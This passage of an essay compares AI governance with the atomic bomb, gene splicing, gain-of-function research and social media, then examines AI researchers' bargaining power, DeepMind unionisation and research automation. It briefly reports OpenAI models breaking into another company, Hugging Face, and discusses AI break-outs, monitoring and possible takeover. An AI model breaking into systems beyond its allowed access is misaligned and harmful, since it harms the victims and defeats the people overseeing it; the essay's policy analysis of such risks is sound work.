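Some lessons carry over, but AI is a harder case than the four main earlier ones. Governments compete over it, as they did over the atomic bomb, and it attracts commercial money, as social media did. No funder has as much power over the field as the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had over gene splicing. AI researchers have one advantage over the physicists of 1945 because their employers still need them, but that may not last long.

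### Five features compared

The table compares the cases on features that help or hinder a concern on its way to becoming a rule.

| Feature | Atomic bomb | Gene splicing | Gain-of-function research | Social media | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Governments | Mostly public funders | Mostly public funders | Advertisers | Mostly investors and customers. Anthropic's shares began trading in November. |
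| Who must agree? | Washington and Moscow | A small field and its funders | A few dozen laboratories and several governments | A handful of companies | Several companies and at least two governments. A Chinese spokesman said China had no plans to slow down. |
| Can outsiders check compliance? | Partly, because test explosions and large plants are hard to hide | Partly, through grants and local committees | Poorly where the money is private or foreign | Yes, for features that users can see | Poorly. Outside evaluators have begun work inside Anthropic, but nobody can yet verify a pause in another country. |
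| Is the harm visible? | Yes, from August 1945 | No, and most of the feared hazards did not exist | Disputed | Yes, but its size is disputed | Partly. OpenAI's models broke into another company in July, but the feared catastrophe has not happened. |
| What does stopping cost? | Military advantage, if the rival continues | A few months' delay to some experiments | Grants and some knowledge of viruses | Advertising revenue | A competitive lead. The top American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. |

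AI has least in common with gene splicing, the most successful of the four campaigns.

### The comparison with Asilomar

In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) compared the biologists' problem with the one facing people worried about AI. She was working for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. In both cases, she found, the risks were new, hard to reason about and potentially too terrible to learn about by trial and error. But eminent biologists had led the campaign over gene splicing, while AI researchers rarely led the work on AI risk. The biologists were also dealing with experiments they could already do, whereas most AI safety work in 2015 prepared for dangers at least fifteen years away.

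Both differences between AI and gene splicing have shrunk since Grace wrote. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio now lead the warnings, and Paul Christiano talks of a possible AI takeover within three years.

Commercial pressure has made a similar agreement harder to reach in AI. Grace cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspects that the biologists agreed more easily because their field was small and less competitive. Paul Berg's advice was that scientists working on public money should win the public's trust early, before companies have a stake in the outcome, but it is too late for AI researchers to follow that advice.

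However, Grace found that biotechnology firms followed the NIH guidelines more rigorously than most universities did, even though nobody could compel them to. The firms had more money to spend on safety and strong reasons to avoid an accident. AI companies might similarly accept precautions that cost little, but the biotechnology firms' compliance is weak evidence that an AI company would give up its lead over its competitors.

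Grace also argues that partial precautions help much less when a single failure would be catastrophic. Suppose a dangerous organism escapes from laboratories about once a month, and better procedures halve that rate. If the organism only causes stomach aches, the procedures prevent half of them, but if the first escape destroys civilisation, they only delay that by about a month. By the same reasoning, monitoring that catches half of all AI break-outs is well worth having against incidents like the one at Hugging Face, but it would only postpone a permanent loss of control.

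Her most uncomfortable finding for AI companies is that scientists were biased in favor of their own work. Berg, James Watson and Maxine Singer all noticed that scientists thought their own experiments were safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. Robert Pollack, who raised the first alarm, said he would probably have explained away his concerns if his own work had been at stake. The belief Jacob Coxon described among Anthropic's staff, that nobody else would be as responsible, fits this pattern. They may be right, but people in their position would tend to believe this even if it were false.

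### The comparison with the bomb

Grace's companion study of Leo Szilard, summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015), is less encouraging. Seeing the danger eleven years early gave Szilard very little control over what happened. He secretly patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, but the patent neither kept the idea secret nor brought it to the military's attention. His later campaign against publication probably slowed the German project a little, but Germany fell far behind for other reasons.

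Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, looked for lessons in the years 1944 to 1951, when governments seriously discussed giving up national control of atomic energy. They found that proposals that would normally seem naive can become official policy when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and world politics is in crisis. AI may be creating such an opening now, since the head of a company that has just sold shares to the public is asking for a legal limit on its speed. But BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* cautions that the world had seen what atomic bombs did to cities, whereas a future technology may do no such visible harm before governments have to decide how to control it.

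*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works, including Zaidi and Dafoe's paper and one by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord points out that Soviet spies got the bomb's secrets out of Los Alamos despite wartime security. He concludes that a leading AI developer could not count on keeping its ideas secret long enough to leave safety research until the end. If Ord is right, the better security that Christiano wants might provide less time than he hopes.

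A third work in the review, by Boudreaux and colleagues, argues that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only later, when each superpower could destroy the other. Dario Amodei's plan to settle limits among democracies first risks a similar rejection, because China could easily see it as an attempt to freeze the American lead.

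Many critics think the nuclear comparison does more harm than good. The bomb is a single kind of weapon, while AI is a general-purpose technology that businesses use for ordinary work. Governments controlled the bomb from the start, but private companies lead in AI. Software is also much harder to find and count than uranium, and experts still disagree about how dangerous AI is. Even the scholars in Hatz's review mostly avoid calling the whole AI competition an arms race.

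Hatz replies that the differences can be instructive, because it is useful to know why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. For example, inspectors cannot easily examine software, so several researchers propose monitoring the advanced chips used to train AI models. Chips are easier to monitor because they are physical objects made by a few companies, but they give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and a trained model can be copied once it leaks.

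Hatz's defence is persuasive about particular policies, but it makes the analogy hard to refute. If similarities and differences both supply lessons, no evidence could count against making the comparison. The review also left out works that discuss the analogy without studying nuclear history in enough depth, so it probably includes too few sceptics to show how often the comparison misleads people.

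The atomic scientists failed to influence how the government used the bomb, and Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis concluded from this that only the decision-maker can reliably affect a decision. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, is not fully convinced, but accepts their point that campaigners must understand the institutions they hope to influence. Langosco's doubt is sensible, because the scientists who won civilian control of atomic energy in 1946 held no office, though they needed a senator's help.

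### Can AI researchers bargain?

By July 1945, when Szilard's petition circulated in Chicago, the army had its bomb and could ignore the people who had made it possible. AI companies still need their researchers, because each model soon becomes obsolete and has to be replaced. Probably a few thousand specialists can do this work. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes companies hiring from the same small pool and reports that Google lost two prominent researchers to rivals in one month of 2026.

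OpenAI's staff showed how strong this position is in November 2023. After the board fired Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within days. But they used their power to restore a chief executive, and Microsoft was offering them all jobs. Employees striking for slower development would be making a harder demand, without such an offer to fall back on.

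Staff have had less success in limiting what their companies do. Lovely recounts in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that Google declined to renew a Pentagon contract called Project Maven in 2019 after employees protested, but Palantir took over the work. In 2024 Google fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government. In 2026 more than 600 employees asked Google to keep its AI out of classified military work, but it still signed a deal with the Pentagon.

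Some researchers at Google DeepMind in London then turned to a union. DeepMind employees who already belonged to the Communication Workers Union voted 98% in favour of asking Google to recognise it voluntarily, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Fortune (2026) confirms that staff in general did not vote, so news reports in May 2026 that staff had voted to unionise overstated what happened. Google refused the request but agreed to talks through a state-backed conciliation service. Reuters reported that if those talks failed, the unions could ask an independent committee to force recognition.

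The employees want Google to restore its promise, dropped in 2025, not to build weapons or surveillance tools. They also want an independent ethics body and a right to refuse work on moral grounds. Some have considered "research strikes", in which staff would stop making major improvements to products such as Gemini but keep doing minor work to avoid detection. Such a strike might protect those taking part, but it would put little pressure on managers unless the union announced it.

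By 1 December the wider ballot of about 1,200 people had not yet taken place. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), a sympathetic account based partly on anonymous interviews, reports that the company thinks staff may bargain only over holiday pay and hours, not over which projects they work on. British law gives the company some support, because an employer forced to recognise a union has to negotiate only about pay, hours and holidays. The ethical demands would therefore depend on Google's agreement or on pressure outside the formal talks.

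That pressure may already be working. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is considering changing contracts that ban staff for life from criticising it, after a researcher, Sofia Liguori, resigned and made the ban public. Google has also let a different union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices, though *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a new law giving unions a right to enter workplaces.

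These campaigns are mainly about who uses AI, and hardly at all about how fast companies develop it. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that American researchers care more about the risk to humanity, and that this concern might start a union movement in the United States. An American union might be able to organize a slowdown that its employers can't, because antitrust law discourages companies from agreeing to slow down but largely exempts unions that act alone in their members' interests. That exemption is untested for a strike at several companies over the pace of AI.

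### What happens when AI does the research?

Lovely argues that AI researchers are working to eliminate their own bargaining power. If AI systems can do all the work of improving AI, companies can replace their most expensive employees with computer chips. A company would then lose almost nothing if its researchers carried out a threat to resign.

Researchers could lose most of their power well before that point. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and can keep its work on schedule with 700. A strike would delay the work only if more than 300 joined. If better AI tools let 100 people do the same work, more than 900 would have to join, and the company could concentrate on keeping 100 loyal.

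Partial automation could also have the opposite effect for a while. If AI does everything except a few difficult tasks, the people who can do those tasks become more valuable, because the rest of the work can't be finished without them. A small group of them might be able to stop a company in the last months before it can run without people. But such a group would be easy to watch and to pay well.

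Axios reports that some researchers already fear their bargaining power will shrink, though nobody knows when. The situation of less specialised staff gives some idea of what that might be like. ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026) describes workers asking to keep their jobs, while DeepMind, according to Steinhorn, has had no layoffs for years.

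Researchers should therefore use their power to secure safeguards that will still work after they lose that power. A right to refuse to work on a project is useful only while the project needs the person who refuses. An independent oversight body could last longer, but DeepMind's history shows that a company's promise to create one is not enough. Google agreed to an ethics board when it bought DeepMind in 2014, and Lovely reports that the board met once. A legal duty that a regulator can enforce would be safer.

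### One lesson from each case

The atomic bomb's lesson for AI researchers is to set conditions on their work while others still need it. Szilard and James Franck set theirs only when the bomb was nearly finished. The scientists' later victory in Congress is a poor model because it came after the public had seen Hiroshima, and an AI catastrophe might leave no time for a similar campaign.

AI researchers could also be as specific as the 1974 letter on gene splicing, in which Berg's group named two types of experiment to defer. Grace notes that the group kept the list short partly so that colleagues would accept it. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement did not name any work to stop. NIH's method of enforcement would not work for AI, because no public agency pays for enough frontier AI research to set its terms. Control over the supply of chips would be the nearest substitute.

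Gain-of-function research shows the need to set limits before the work is done. For AI, that means limits on training and internal testing, where the Hugging Face break-in began. But officials could not copy the 2014 pause on a short list of risky projects, because a general-purpose model gains useful and dangerous abilities from the same training. For example, a model that gets better at repairing software usually gets better at breaking into it.

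In the case of social media, legal access to Meta's records did more to change the company than its designers' apologies did. Legislators could require AI companies to keep their safety test results and give them to a regulator, even if nobody has sued. Relying on the courts to act after the harm is done would be much riskier with AI. Meta and the states that sued it were both still functioning when they settled, which might not be true of an AI company and a government after an AI disaster.
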